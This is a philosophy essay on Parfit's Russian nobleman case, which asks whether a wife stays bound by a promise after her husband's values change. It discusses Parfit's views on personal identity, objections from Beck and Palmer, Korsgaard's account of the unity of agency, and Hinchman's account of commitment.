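# Binding Commitments When a Person's Own Values Change

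## The Russian nobleman and the question his case raises

In moral philosophy, the problem of commitment under value change concerns what happens to a commitment when the person who made it no longer holds the values behind it. Someone signs away money, writes instructions for doctors, or asks a friend to hold them to a plan, partly because they suspect they will feel differently later. When they do, the people who have to act, such as a spouse, doctor, or trustee, face two conflicting sets of wishes from the same person.

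Much of the discussion starts from a brief story by Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, who wrote about what makes someone the same person over time and how much that matters. Parfit told an early version in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and a partly reworded one in section 110 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), under the heading "The Nineteenth Century Russian". Many readers call its main character the Russian nobleman.

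### The case

A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind and asks her to revoke it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist, and to regard the husband who makes that request as only his later self.

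She promises. By middle age his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document. He adds that he now releases her from her promise.

Parfit rules out the easy reasons for siding with the young man. If a friend makes you promise to withhold cigarettes and then begs you for one, you may think you are still bound by the promise, but that is because addiction clouds your friend's judgement. The Sirens' song likewise clouded the judgement of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear it without steering towards them. But the wife does not think that her husband has lost the ability to judge, and she shares the common view that a person of sound mind can always release others from any promise they made to him. Parfit compares the case to that of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order, but then orders a retreat,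 which the troops should obey.

Even so, Parfit thinks she might plausibly regard herself as still bound by the promise. It might seem to her that she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband now asks would betray the young man she married. This way of talking treats one life as a series of successive selves. Parfit argues for taking it seriously, though he does not claim that there are literally two men. In a note to the 1973 paper, he imagines the wife asking herself whether she loves her husband, finding the question baffling, and then realising that she does love someone, her husband's earlier self. By 1984 he makes the point in the main text and without hesitation, saying that she loves the young man and not the middle-aged one.

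The young man's arrangement has three parts, which retellings tend to blur. One is a document that transfers the land to the peasants. Once he has signed it, the transfer requires nothing more from him, so neither laziness nor second thoughts will stop it. The story does not address whether a real court would enforce such a document.

The wife's power to consent makes the gift reversible. Parfit's wording is a little loose, since the document "can be revoked only with his wife's consent", which gives her a veto, yet the husband asks her to revoke it, as if the power were hers alone. Either way, the gift stands unless she agrees. If the young man had made it irrevocable, his older self could still have regretted it, but nobody would have had a decision to make.

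Her promise governs how she uses that power. She would otherwise be free to weigh the peasants' need against the household's income and her husband's present wishes, but she has undertaken in advance to refuse. If she breaks her promise, the revocation still takes effect and the peasants lose the land, so the plan depends on her keeping her word even though it looks like a legal arrangement.

### "Corrupted"

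In the 1973 version, the young man asks his wife to regard the man he may become "only as his later self". In the 1984 version, this becomes "only as his corrupted later self", and the rest of the speech is almost the same.

The older man was no more likeable in the earlier version. Both texts describe him as "middle-aged and cynical", but that phrase comes from Parfit's account of what the wife may come to believe after seeing how her husband turned out. The young man himself calls his older self "corrupted", years in advance.

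Calling the husband's self "corrupted" rather than "later" implies that he has changed for the worse, not only that time has passed and something has changed. This gives the wife a reason to refuse him that has nothing to do with her promise. If he has become a worse man, and giving the land to the peasants is right, she could refuse on those grounds even if she had promised nothing. A reader who sides with her may therefore be doing so only because they favor the peasants.

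*Gauging Personal Identity*, a post on the London School of Economics' philosophy forum, raises the possibility that the Russian case gets some of its force from a "Phineas Gage effect". Gage was an American railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his skull in 1848, and people often say that he survived as a different man. According to *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, people say this partly because the change was so large and partly because it was for the worse.

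Psychologists' "good-true-self" theory would explain the pattern. It holds that people by default see everyone as having a fundamentally good inner essence, so someone who declines morally seems to be moving away from who they really are, and someone who improves seems to be getting closer. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* applies the theory to drug users. In those experiments, whether a character started or stopped taking a drug mattered far less than whether the change was morally good or bad. This doesn't show that the wife is mistaken, but it does suggest being careful with one's first reaction to the story, particularly in the 1984 wording.

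Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, reports that the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard reads the case with no corruption in it. On her reading, the nobleman does not expect to become irrational and "simply believes that when he is older he is going to have different values". Garnett contrasts him with a thoroughly virtuous person who has good evidence that she will one day suffer a moral collapse and stop responding to some important class of moral reasons. She may have a duty to act now to limit the damage. The young Russian sounds like her because he uses the word "corrupted" in his speech, but without it he could simply be a man who expects his values to change and intends his present ones to prevail.

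### The terms

A *commitment* is an act by which someone limits in advance what they, or others acting for them, may later do. Telling your sister that you will drive her to the airport on Friday is a commitment. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, separates commitments to other people, such as promising and pledging, from commitments that people make to themselves, such as intending and resolving. The Russian couple's case involves both kinds. The young man, who later changes, intends to give away the land. He does not trust this intention to last, so he backs it up with a document and a promise from his wife.

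A *claim* is what others owe a person, such as the keeping of a promise or control of some resource. If you lend your neighbour a ladder, you have a claim to get it back. *Release*, which philosophers also call waiver, is the act of freeing someone from a promise they made to you. If a friend has promised to help you move house on Saturday and you tell her not to bother, she can make other plans.

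*Value change* is a lasting change in what a person cares about. For example, a keen hunter comes to feel that the lives of deer matter and sells his guns. If he sold them because he had learned that the local herd was diseased, only his beliefs about the facts would have changed, and if he stayed in one morning because the bed was warm, that would be a passing urge. Parfit (1971), in *On "The Importance of Self-Identity"*, describes value change from the inside. A man looks back at his past behaviour, and the person who did it seems a stranger because what he "wanted, thought, and admired" has all changed since.

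The Russian nobleman's case would be much easier if his factual beliefs had changed but his values had not. Suppose that in middle age he cared about the peasants as much as ever, but had become convinced that dividing the estates into small plots would ruin them. He would make the same request to his wife, and she could reasonably think that his younger self would have made it too, had he known this. Parfit's version is hard because the nobleman has lost the ideals themselves.

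*Value drift* is a gradual change in a person's values that they neither choose nor reason their way into. A teacher takes a job in a poor district because she wants to help the children there. Fifteen years later she mostly cares about her timetable, and she can't say when that changed. Parfit says the Russian's ideals "fade", which sounds like drift. But he does not rule out that argument played a part, and the story would fit nearly as well if the Russian had slowly been persuaded out of socialism by his reading.

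### Two rules

One answer to the wife's problem is the *original-values rule*, under which others should honour a claim according to the values the person held when the commitment was made. On this rule she should refuse, and the peasants get the land. The opposing answer is the *current-values rule*, under which others should honour a claim according to the values the person holds now. On this rule the husband's release frees her from any obligation to refuse.

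Whether the current-values rule also requires her to consent depends on what claim the husband has. If his only claim comes from her promise, releasing her from it leaves her free to do as she thinks best, and she might still refuse because she would like the peasants to have the land. If he also has a claim to control the estates, she should consent under this rule, whatever she thinks of his reasons.

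Neither rule depends on whether the values are good. In a reversed version of the story, a young reactionary signs a document to keep the estates out of the peasants' hands forever, gets the same promise from his wife, and becomes a socialist at fifty. Under the original-values rule, she should still refuse if he asks her to revoke the document. Anyone who was sure that the wife should refuse in Parfit's version, but is less sure here, was probably relying on something other than the rule.

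### Three questions

Whether the wife should refuse depends on three different matters, which Parfit's story combines in a single conversation between husband and wife.

The older man must also decide whether he has reason to ask for the revocation at all, and he could decide against it even if his wife were willing. Perhaps giving up the land is right and he no longer sees that. In a variation Garnett offers, the young man thinks that every nobleman has reason to give his inheritance to his own serfs. This commits him to thinking the same of himself at fifty, so he must regard keeping the land as a failure on his older self's part. If he thought only "this is what I happen to care about", he would have no such complaint, because his older self would just have different tastes.

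The wife made her promise to her husband, and the man now releasing her from it is, in the ordinary sense, the same person. Parfit wants to cast doubt on whether that settles the matter. She may also owe something to the man she now lives with, which could include considering his wishes before deciding what happens to the family's fortune. Parfit never mentions anyone telling the peasants about the document. If somebody had promised them the land, they would have a claim of their own, and nothing the husband said to his wife could release anyone from it.

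The remaining question is who has the right to decide about the land. The young man signs the document years before he inherits, so he is giving away land he does not yet own. In *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), the philosopher Simon Beck objects that the young man is signing away his later self's inheritance, although on Parfit's own account of promising one self cannot commit another. Whether or not the objection succeeds, it concerns only the estates. The wife could have made a valid promise in support of the document even if her husband had no right to sign it.

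The answers can also conflict. The wife might owe it to the young man to refuse the older man's request, while the older man has every right to the estates, in which case she cannot do right by both. Or the husband might be entitled to ask and the wife free to agree, even though there are better reasons to make the gift.

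## Parfit's argument that a promise is owed to an earlier self

The wife doesn't doubt her husband's judgement, so she can think her promise still binds her after he releases her from it only if he is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit's argument for this starts with what makes a man of fifty the same person as a man of twenty-five.

### The Simple View and the Complex View

In the 1973 paper, Parfit sorts accounts of what makes someone the same person over time into two groups. On the *Simple View*, being the same person is a fact beyond any facts about body, memory and character, and it holds completely or not at all. People who believe in an indivisible soul usually hold this view. Parfit thinks people also hold it if they feel that, whatever happens, a given future person must be either them or somebody else. On the *Complex View*, being the same person consists only in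 bodily and psychological links between earlier and later times, which can be stronger or weaker.

Parfit compares people to nations. A historian can say how far England's people and political system carried over after the Norman Conquest. Once you know that, there is no deeper fact about whether the old nation "really" ended in 1066. Most people accept this about nations. Parfit's rough test of which view you hold is whether you accept it about yourself.

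On the Complex View, one can still say without qualification that the husband is the same person as the young man. Parfit compares this with kinship. In one sense, all your relatives are equally your relatives. But if your cousins demanded as large a share of your estate as your children, arguing that they were equally related to you, nobody would take them seriously. He thinks "but he is just as much the same person" is true in this limited sense, and that on the Complex View it settles very little.

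In one argument for the Complex View, you imagine surgeons replacing a few of your cells with cells like Greta Garbo's, then a few more, until the person on the table is exactly like Garbo. Suikkanen explains in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that the Simple View implies you vanish at some precise point in this series, although the people on either side of that point differ by only a handful of cells. Parfit found that absurd. One reply is that the point exists but we can't know where it is. Parfit held some version of the Complex View for the rest of his life, except briefly in the 1990s, when he thought that each of us is a human animal. He renamed it the Reductionist View in 1984.

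### Connectedness, continuity and successive selves

Psychological *connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a desire or character trait. Psychological *continuity* is an overlapping chain of such links. You may remember nothing of a particular Tuesday twenty years ago, but on Wednesday you remembered that Tuesday, on Thursday you remembered Wednesday, and so on up to this morning.

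*What We Believe Ourselves To Be*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, defines connectedness and continuity more exactly. Connectedness over a day is *strong* if the number of direct links is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. Continuity is a chain of strong connectedness. Parfit needs the chain because identity is transitive (if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C), while strong connectedness is not. You are strongly connected to yourself yesterday, and yesterday's self was strongly connected to the self of the day before, but you are not strongly connected to yourself twenty years ago. So Parfit defines being the same person by continuity, provided that it has the right kind of cause and that nobody else is continuous with the earlier person in the same way.

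On Parfit's own definition, the Russian husband is the person his wife married, because the chain of psychological connections between his younger and older selves never broke. Only connectedness has weakened, so the argument about the promise depends on connectedness mattering in its own right.

Parfit defends this with examples. Suppose you learn that in two days you will remember nothing from before tomorrow. Most people would be very upset, even though the chain of memory would be unbroken. Or suppose you will gradually stop loving everyone you now love, with no break in the chain. Most people would mind that too. These examples are convincing, but they concern what a person has reason to regret in his own future, not what other people owe him.

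When connectedness has weakened greatly, Parfit suggests using "I" only for the part of a life to which the speaker now has the strongest links, and assigning the rest to earlier or later selves. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines people whose bodies last forever but whose memories, characters and plans carry over for only about five hundred years. If one of them said "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", listeners couldn't assume that he remembered the trip, or that he had been anything like his present self when he made it. He would mislead them less by saying that an earlier self went.

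Parfit warns against taking talk of earlier and later selves literally. A self is not a newly discovered kind of thing, and asking when one ended is like asking what marked the end of medieval England. He also says that such talk suits only lives with a sharp break. Where the links weaken gradually, we have to speak directly about how much connectedness remains. Yet about twenty pages later he introduces a young man whose ideals *fade* and describes the result in terms of two selves. Perhaps the fading was quick, but Parfit doesn't say so.

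Parfit also separates two uses of the phrase "later self" in his notes to the 1973 paper. A speaker may mean only that the links are weak, or may imply that their weakness changes what people owe or deserve. Parfit admits that the wife uses the phrase in the second way. So her saying "he is only my husband's later self" can't prove that her promise stands, because she is already assuming that weak links matter morally.

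### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone can owe a promise to one self within a person's life, rather than to the whole person.
2. Only the one who received a promise can release the person who made it.
3. Two parts of a life count as different selves, for this purpose, if the connectedness between them is weak enough.
4. Losing his ideals has left the husband that weakly connected to the young man who received the promise.
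5. So the husband cannot release his wife. Nobody else can either, because the self who could have done it is gone.

To support the opening claim, Parfit points out that some of our feelings already attach to one period of a person's life. He quotes a novel by Solzhenitsyn in which Nadya, after waiting fourteen years for her husband, dreads that a stranger with his name will walk in. If love can be for the man as he was, perhaps loyalty can be too. But people who make a promise to "you" don't normally mean "you, for as long as you think like this". The young Russian has to ask for that reading explicitly, so the claim is easier to accept in his case than for promises in general.

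Parfit accepts the ordinary rule that only the person who received a promise can release someone from it. He compares the wife's position to that of someone who promised a friend to help the friend's children. The friend has since died, so no one can cancel the promise.

The moral argument depends mostly on the idea that weak connectedness can make the later man a different self *for the purposes of promising*. Parfit supports this with an undefended assumption that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to say that it matters less, and in extreme cases not at all. For example, we have weaker duties to remote relatives than to close ones. He also applies the assumption to punishment. In the 1984 book, a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl, and Parfit thinks that the man may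 no longer deserve to be punished.

He had once used a similar principle to argue that we may care less about our distant future, but by then he had also conceded that it couldn't support this conclusion by itself. The philosopher Shelly Kagan had pointed out that an opponent could treat personal identity as the exception. Parfit answered that we can rationally think friendship, indebtedness, complicity and many other relations less important when they hold to a lesser degree. Since connectedness is one of our two reasons for caring about our own future, he concluded that it can't be irrational to care less when there is less of it. He thought nobody could defensibly deny this.

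In 1984 Parfit says only that it is plausible that weaker links between earlier and later selves make for a weaker commitment. When he says in the 1973 paper that the Complex View "supports" a moral claim, he means that the claim is more plausible than it would be if the Simple View were true. It may still be less plausible than its denial. Some people think that children inherit their parents' commitments, and if that is coherent, so is the view that later selves inherit the commitments of earlier ones. So you could accept everything Parfit says about persons and still hold that the husband can release his wife from her promise.

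The 1984 book adds a more extreme claim, that no past commitment ever binds anyone, because on the Complex View identity is a less "deep" fact than we thought. Parfit calls both this claim and its denial defensible. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, is puzzled about what "less deep" means and why metaphysical depth should affect practical importance. These are good questions to ask about the extreme claim, which would weaken every promise, including one made this morning. The nobleman's case doesn't need the idea of depth, because it depends on how weak the links are between two particular periods of a life.

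### Makers and receivers

Every promise involves two people, so questions about identity arise for both the person who makes it and the person who receives it. Suppose a woman promises at twenty to look after a friend's garden every summer, and at fifty she has hardly anything in common with her younger self. The Complex View gives some support to the idea that the promise no longer binds her.

If it is the friend who changes, careful wording can prevent the problem. The friend can ask me to promise "I shall help you, and all your later selves". No one doubts that I can promise one person to help another, as when I promise a mother to help her children, so I can clearly promise to help someone's later selves. The promise "I, and all my later selves, shall help you" doesn't work as well, because someone could reply that I can bind only my present self, just as I can't bind my brother.

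Under Parfit's argument, a loss of ideals can favour either the original-values rule or the current-values rule, depending on whether the person who changed made the promise or received it. Suppose the young Russian had also promised the land to the peasants directly. On the Complex View, the older man could say with some plausibility that this promise binds him less than it did, or not at all, which favours his current values. His wife's promise would still bind her, because she made it to the young man, and this favours his original values. Parfit's argument is therefore not a general defence of the original-values rule, but it does give the young man a reason to rely on his wife's word instead of swearing an oath himself.

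The protective wording is best read as making the promise to the later selves too, so that they can decline it. Suppose a man of thirty gets his sister to promise Sunday lunch to him and all his later selves, and at sixty he would rather eat alone. If only the self who heard the promise could cancel it, she would have to keep cooking lunches he no longer wants. The young Russian, by contrast, wants his later self to have no say, which is one reason why, as Parfit says, such a case would be rare.

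### Beck's objections

In the 1989 article, Beck grants for the sake of argument that you can bind only yourself by a promise and that only the person you promised can release you. He then argues that Parfit applies these principles to the husband's release and forgets them everywhere else.

Beck starts with the estates, which the young man signs away at his later self's expense. On Parfit's principles, Beck says, the young man may give away only land that he himself, the socialist, would come to own. A defender of Parfit can reply that the promise binds the wife and asks nothing of the older man. If your neighbour has promised a friend never to sell you a field, you may be annoyed, but you haven't acquired a duty. This answers Beck's objection to the promise, but the document is harder to defend, because the young Russian doesn't yet own the estates. A father who gives away his fortune also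 leaves his sons poorer without binding them to anything, but he owns the fortune.

The defender might reply that promises attach to selves but property belongs to whole persons. Parfit leaves room for this, since he says that we apply only some of our principles to selves. There is also a decent reason for it, because a land registry has to identify owners and can't measure anyone's connectedness. But if the land belongs to the whole person, the man of fifty owns it as fully as a man of twenty-five would have, and the young man's special attachment to his ideals gives him no extra authority over it. Beck's objection to the document therefore survives. It would fail only if the husband inherited the land while he was still a socialist, and Parfit doesn't say whether he did.

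Beck next argues that the wife would be a new self too. Some twenty years have passed, and Parfit says that he himself remembers little from twenty years back. If that is enough to produce a new husband, it should also produce a new wife, who never promised anything. A defender of Parfit has a fairly easy answer. Parfit introduces the case by supposing that the receiver of the promise changes much more than its maker, and Beck accepts that the wife has had no comparable change of ideals, so she can be the same self even though her husband isn't.

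The answer doesn't deal with Beck's milder version, on which the wife has changed somewhat and her obligation is therefore somewhat weaker. Parfit agrees that this may happen. Real couples also tend to change together, and then the argument gives no clear result. It would be strange, too, if the promise bound a wife who had stayed exactly the same but not one who had developed. The defender could say that the wife's later self inherits the promise. But people also inherit debts owed to the dead, and can forgive them. If commitments pass to later selves, it is hard to see why the husband's later self shouldn't have inherited the power to release her.

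In *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, Palmer objects to this approach on the grounds that we ask people for promises because we expect them to change. If a promise kept its full force only while its maker stayed the same, we would hardly need it, since the maker would be willing anyway. In his example, a rich investor finds a struggling artist about to jump off a bridge and pays to launch his career in return for a promise of help if the investor ever needs it. Years later the artist is famous and the investor, ruined by dishonest employees, is living on the street. Both have changed almost beyond recognition, and Palmer says that on Parfit's view the artist could reasonably claim to owe the tramp nothing special.

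The investor's own transformation does little to weaken Parfit's argument, since Parfit can read the promise as covering the investor's later selves. The artist's transformation is the real problem. Parfit could note that his view only makes the artist's excuse more plausible than it would otherwise be, and that gratitude would still require the artist to help. But most people think the artist owes help because he *promised*, and they would be right to find the excuse shabby. Palmer also asks what it could mean to be only partly obliged to keep a secret. This seems answerable, since lesser reasons can justify breaking a weaker promise. You might break it to spare someone embarrassment, and not only to prevent serious harm. Palmer's point about what promises are for is a stronger objection than this one.

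Beck's third objection is that the husband still has links to the young man. Losing his socialism didn't erase his memories, his other traits or his other projects. The wife made her promise to her young husband, and not only "to the socialist aspect of him". So if she is still obligated to some degree, he should still have some power to release her. Beck says no one can tell whether her obligation and his power cancel out.

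Suppose that the wife's own changes have left her promise at 0.8 of its original strength, and that the husband still has 0.6 of the young man's power to release her. If a partial release removes that fraction of the obligation, 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32 of her original obligation remains, or about a third. She would have a reason to refuse him, but a fairly modest household need might outweigh it. The figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones. Someone who thinks that a release either works or doesn't would need a cut-off instead, and would have to say where it falls and why.

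The best reply on Parfit's behalf is that some links are more relevant than others. The promise was about the husband's ideals, so it matters little that he still remembers their wedding and hates cold weather. The result is then much clearer, but this reply replaces a general measure of connectedness with a judgement about which links count for which promise. The Complex View offers the wife no guidance on how to make that judgement. Given Parfit's warning about gradual change, I think this is the most damaging of Beck's objections.

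Beck's last argument is partly a joke but has a serious side. Marriage rests on a promise, so if the wife has become a new self, her vow has lapsed. She is then no longer the Russian's wife and has no power under the document to consent to anything. If the husband has become a new self, the vow ended with the old self's death, and she is his widow. Parfit has a good answer to the widow part, because he says only that a change of self is like death *in certain ways*, and the husband is plainly alive. Being married is also a legal status, which lasts until the law ends it, however much the couple have changed. But the vow is a moral undertaking as well, and Parfit offers no wording that would carry it forward to the maker's later self. Beck concludes that no one who accepts Parfit's view could sincerely make a long-term promise. That goes too far, because I can sincerely make a promise while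 expecting my later self to take it over. Still, I think the view leaves vows for life weaker than most people who make them suppose.

### Whether the young man can decide what is essential to him

Much of the story's force comes from the young man's claim that his ideals are essential to him, but claiming this does not make it true.

Parfit doesn't think the husband's speech as a young man makes him a new self later. We can choose when to *speak* of a new self, he says, but sincere talk of selves expresses beliefs, and people don't choose their beliefs. Someone who announced that only his past self robbed the bank this morning would fool nobody. The belief that counts in the story is the wife's. It seems to her that the young man she loved is gone, and that "they are the same person" leaves out most of the truth. If she saw her husband as the same man, only older and more conservative, his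 speech from years before wouldn't make her believe otherwise.

Beck is blunter in *Going Narrative* (2008). By then he had given up his opposition to the Complex View, but he still thought that Parfit should never have used the example. He calls it "neither here nor there" that the Russian *says* he wouldn't survive. On a view that bases identity on causal links between mental states, the older man survives because he has plenty of such links to the younger one. Parfit could accept this, since he never claims that the husband is literally a new person. But it counts against the idea that the husband has lost so much connectedness that we should treat him as someone else.

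The older man can make a declaration too. He can say that he used to think his politics were the core of him, but he lost them and is still here. He has gone through the change, which the young man could only imagine. That doesn't prove the older man right, since people often underrate what they have lost. But declarations can't settle the matter, because the two men's declarations contradict each other.

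The American philosopher Marya Schechtman, whose work Beck is criticising, looks instead at how the older man relates to his old values. She imagines him learning that his comrades are corrupt, or coming to see his enthusiasm as well-meant but naive. In those versions he still feels drawn to what he once cared about, and she thinks he has developed rather than been replaced. She calls this sympathy "empathic access". In her telling of the original story, the change comes from outside, as wealth corrupts him, and he loses this access. Parfit says only that the ideals may fade with time.

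Her test has an advantage over the young man's speech because it depends on what actually happened to him. Beck offers himself at sixteen as a counterexample. He cringes when he remembers what he did, which requires seeing those actions as his own, yet he has no sympathy with the values behind them. This is a good counterexample if the question is whether he is still the same person, but it doesn't show that he would have the right to cancel a promise made to the sixteen-year-old.

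In his declaration, the young man tells his wife how much the ideals mean to him and warns her that he expects to ask her to give way, so she can't later say that she misunderstood what she was agreeing to. This gives her reason to hesitate before consenting. But on the common view of release, which she shares, the receiver of a promise can waive it whatever its content. If the husband at fifty is still that receiver, nothing the young man said can take that power away from him.

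## The reply that one agent persists through the change

On Parfit's view, the wife has reason to doubt that the man releasing her is the man she made her promise to, because so few psychological links join the two. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard tries to remove that reason. She grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes you identical to whoever will occupy your body in twenty years, but she argues that you still have to regard that person as the same agent as yourself, because you couldn't otherwise act or plan.

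### Why acting takes one agent

She first asks what makes you one person at a single moment, rather than over time. You are reading, perhaps tapping a foot and getting thirsty, and some of your ambitions and vices conflict. If no soul unites all this, something else must do so.

Korsgaard's first ground is that your motives conflict and you have only one body. Surgeons sometimes cut the nerves that join the two halves of a patient's brain, and in certain experiments each half then acts without knowing what the other is doing. One such patient tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other at the same time. Korsgaard imagines the halves of your own brain disagreeing and sending conflicting orders to your limbs. Neither half would get anything done, so they have to reach a single decision somehow.

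The other ground is the standpoint you take when you deliberate. You can't deliberate by waiting to see which desire moves you to act, even if the strongest one always does. You think of yourself as something over and above your desires, with reasons for acting on one rather than another. That commits you to some principle or way of choosing that you regard as your own.

Neither ground yet shows that the same agent continues into the future. The body lasts, but a series of agents could control it in turn. Korsgaard thinks the kinds of things people choose count against this. Careers, friendships and looking after your health take years, and they make sense only if the person who starts them expects to carry them on. She reverses the usual view that you lead one life because you are one person: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

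Korsgaard thinks it concedes too much even to say that the present self strikes a bargain with later selves because each needs the others' help. In her view, this assumes a present self that already has reasons of its own, apart from any future. If you set aside every reason that comes from a plan reaching beyond today, it is hard to say what such a self would want. She also objects that Parfit uses metaphysics to decide which future desires you should treat as yours, moving from "is" to "ought" without an argument.

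This kind of unity can survive drastic change, depending on where the change comes from. In philosophers' stories about mad surgeons who alter someone's character, Korsgaard suspects that the interference produces much of the sense of loss. A coward who chose the operation because he wanted to be brave would have changed himself. "You are not a different person just because you are very different," she writes. The links that matter most to her are "authorial" ones, such as beliefs and desires that you arrived at or endorsed rather than merely kept since childhood.

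By this test, how the Russian changed matters more than how much he changed. If he argued his way out of socialism, he is the author of his conservatism and the same agent as before. If comfort wore away his ideals while he wasn't paying attention, the link is weaker, though this is unlike being altered by a surgeon, since people are partly responsible for what they let slide. Korsgaard notes that drastic change after a tragedy is hard to classify, and value drift seems just as hard. The test also applies to him as a young man. If he picked up his socialism from friends and never examined it, it may have been less his own than the views he worked out later.

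### The nobleman at war with himself

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard uses the Russian to illustrate a distinction between private and public reasons. A private reason has force only for the person who has it, while a public reason has force for other people too. If two people want the same object and each has a private reason to shoot the other for it, each can admit that the other's reason is just as good and conclude only that he had better shoot first. Korsgaard holds that you must treat the reasons of your own past and future selves as public, or you won't be a unified agent over time.

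Korsgaard, as quoted by Garnett, writes that the young Russian "doesn't think of his future reasons as reasons". He thinks of them as obstacles and arranges for his younger self to defeat his older self. Korsgaard calls this a civil war in his soul and concludes that he fails as an agent.

She makes a further point about the wife, quoted in Chappell's (2010) *Book Review. Self-Constitution*. The wife is supposed to hold her husband to giving up the estates by keeping her own promise. "But if she can do this, why can't he?" Chappell takes the point to be that anyone who can hand over responsibility for his future conduct can also take responsibility for it, unless something like mental illness prevents him. The young man should examine the conservative's opinions, not merely forecast them as he might a neighbour's. He should decide which of the two men is right and identify with that one now.

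Part of the answer to Korsgaard's question is that the wife expects to go on caring about her promise, while her husband expects to stop caring about the peasants. But she can refuse him without being a socialist, because she only has to keep her word when it has become inconvenient. A man who has lost his ideals could do the same, but the husband has given his word to nobody except himself, so he would need some reason to treat an old decision as settled after rejecting the grounds for it.

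Korsgaard charges that the young man manages his later self when he should be deciding with him. He can't consult a man who doesn't exist yet, but he can hear out the best case for conservatism. If he does that and still thinks his older self will be wrong, he has met Korsgaard's demand and still has a motive to sign. The virtuous person in Garnett's example, who foresees her own moral collapse, is in that position. So the charge applies only to a man who expects his values to become merely different, which is how Korsgaard reads him. But in Parfit's 1984 text the young man calls his later self "corrupted", so he has already taken a view about who is right.

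Part of the charge still applies to him. Garnett, criticising Korsgaard's talk of unity, points out that republican constitutions deliberately divide power between institutions and are not defective for doing so. Likewise, there is nothing wrong with giving your wife a veto. But she has promised to use it whatever he says, and a second chamber ordered to vote no regardless of the arguments no longer acts as a check. Korsgaard holds that a good agent's principles are "provisionally universal", meaning that she acts on them in every case but will revise them if a case turns up that she hadn't thought of. The young man could have asked his wife to refuse unless he came to her with a consideration he had overlooked, but the promise he asked for binds her even if the older man is right.

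### What this means for the wife

If one agent persists, the man asking to be let off is the man she made the promise to, so she no longer has Parfit's reason for ignoring the release. Parfit (1982) compares a person to a nation, but Korsgaard prefers the comparison to a state, which exists once citizens have adopted a way of settling conflicts and authorized certain bodies to speak for them all. Foreign governments deal with whoever is now in office, however much the country's culture has changed. On this model, the wife should deal with the husband who now speaks for himself.

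New governments also inherit treaties and debts, however, and the older man can't dismiss the document as a stranger's. On Korsgaard's view, the reasons of past selves count as well as those of future ones. A husband of fifty who says only "I was a boy" is treating his old reasons as mere facts about someone, just as the young man treated his future reasons. So before his wife consents, she can fairly ask what was wrong with the arguments that once convinced him. If he has an answer, he is doing what Korsgaard asks. If he mentions only the cost of repairing the roof, he has released her from her promise but given her little reason to revoke the gift.

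Practical unity doesn't determine which decision should win. Chappell applies the account to the painter Gauguin, who left his family to paint in Tahiti, and guesses that Korsgaard wouldn't simply remind him of his wedding vows, since people sometimes promise rashly or under an illusion. The answer would depend on which Gauguin he decides is the real one, provided he decides correctly. The Russian can likewise organise his life around socialism at twenty-five and around his estates at fifty. Unity requires him to choose between them, but whether he chooses correctly depends on whether the peasants should have the land. The account favours the later man only on the narrower question of release, because he now speaks for the whole person.

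### Looking back from the end of the plan

Korsgaard thinks that the self who decides and the self who acts must share a principle. Hinchman denies this, though he agrees that an agent must be unified over time. On his account, when you commit yourself, you look ahead to a third perspective, which he calls "twice-future". This is the perspective you will have at a still later time, when you look back on how your decision guided your action.

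He reaches this view through a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two. The money arrives in the morning, whether or not you later drink the toxin. Kavka concluded that you can't form the intention, because you know that by noon you would have no reason to drink. Michael Bratman, who works on intention and planning, explained this by arguing that to intend something, you must expect that you won't regret doing it and that you would regret not doing it.

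Hinchman builds a variant that meets Bratman's condition. You have an important lecture to prepare, and reopening the question in the morning would be worse for you than being ill. So you wouldn't regret drinking without a second thought, and you would regret reconsidering. He thinks you still can't intend to drink, because your lack of regret has nothing to do with drinking the toxin. He concludes that you must expect not to regret having *trusted* the self who made the decision. When you feel this "trust regret", you ask yourself what you could have been thinking. It is separate from regret about the act, since you can wish you had never bought a house that later flooded and still think you were right to trust your judgement when you bought it.

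Hinchman doesn't discuss the Russian, but his account can be applied to him. Suppose that the man inherits at forty and lives to eighty without ever coming to endorse his youthful plan, and that he foresaw this when he signed. Someone who resists a passing temptation expects to be glad afterwards, but the Russian doesn't, because he would look back on giving up the land with the same outlook he had when he gave it up, just as in the toxin case. On Hinchman's account, then, he can't commit *himself* to the gift. He can only arrange for it to happen without his further agreement. Kavka's rules forbid external mechanisms, such as a machine that administers the toxin, and the young man's document, which his wife is to uphold, is a similar mechanism.

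This doesn't make the scheme irrational. Hinchman distinguishes concluding what to do from committing yourself to doing it. A conclusion only has to make sense to someone who could be in on the plan, even if its target would never accept it. The young man's plan makes sense to his wife, who is in on it, though its target is the man he will be at fifty. It fails as a commitment to himself because it won't make sense to him when he looks back at that age.

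He might reply that the old man's regret will be unfair, and Hinchman allows you to form an intention even if you expect to regret it unfairly. If the old man resented only the loss of money, that would arguably be unfair, since he knew about the loss when he signed. It would be less unfair for him to complain that a youth who had never run an estate had no business deciding its future. Hinchman leaves the details of fairness aside, and husband and wife could easily argue about what is fair in the same terms as they argue about the land.

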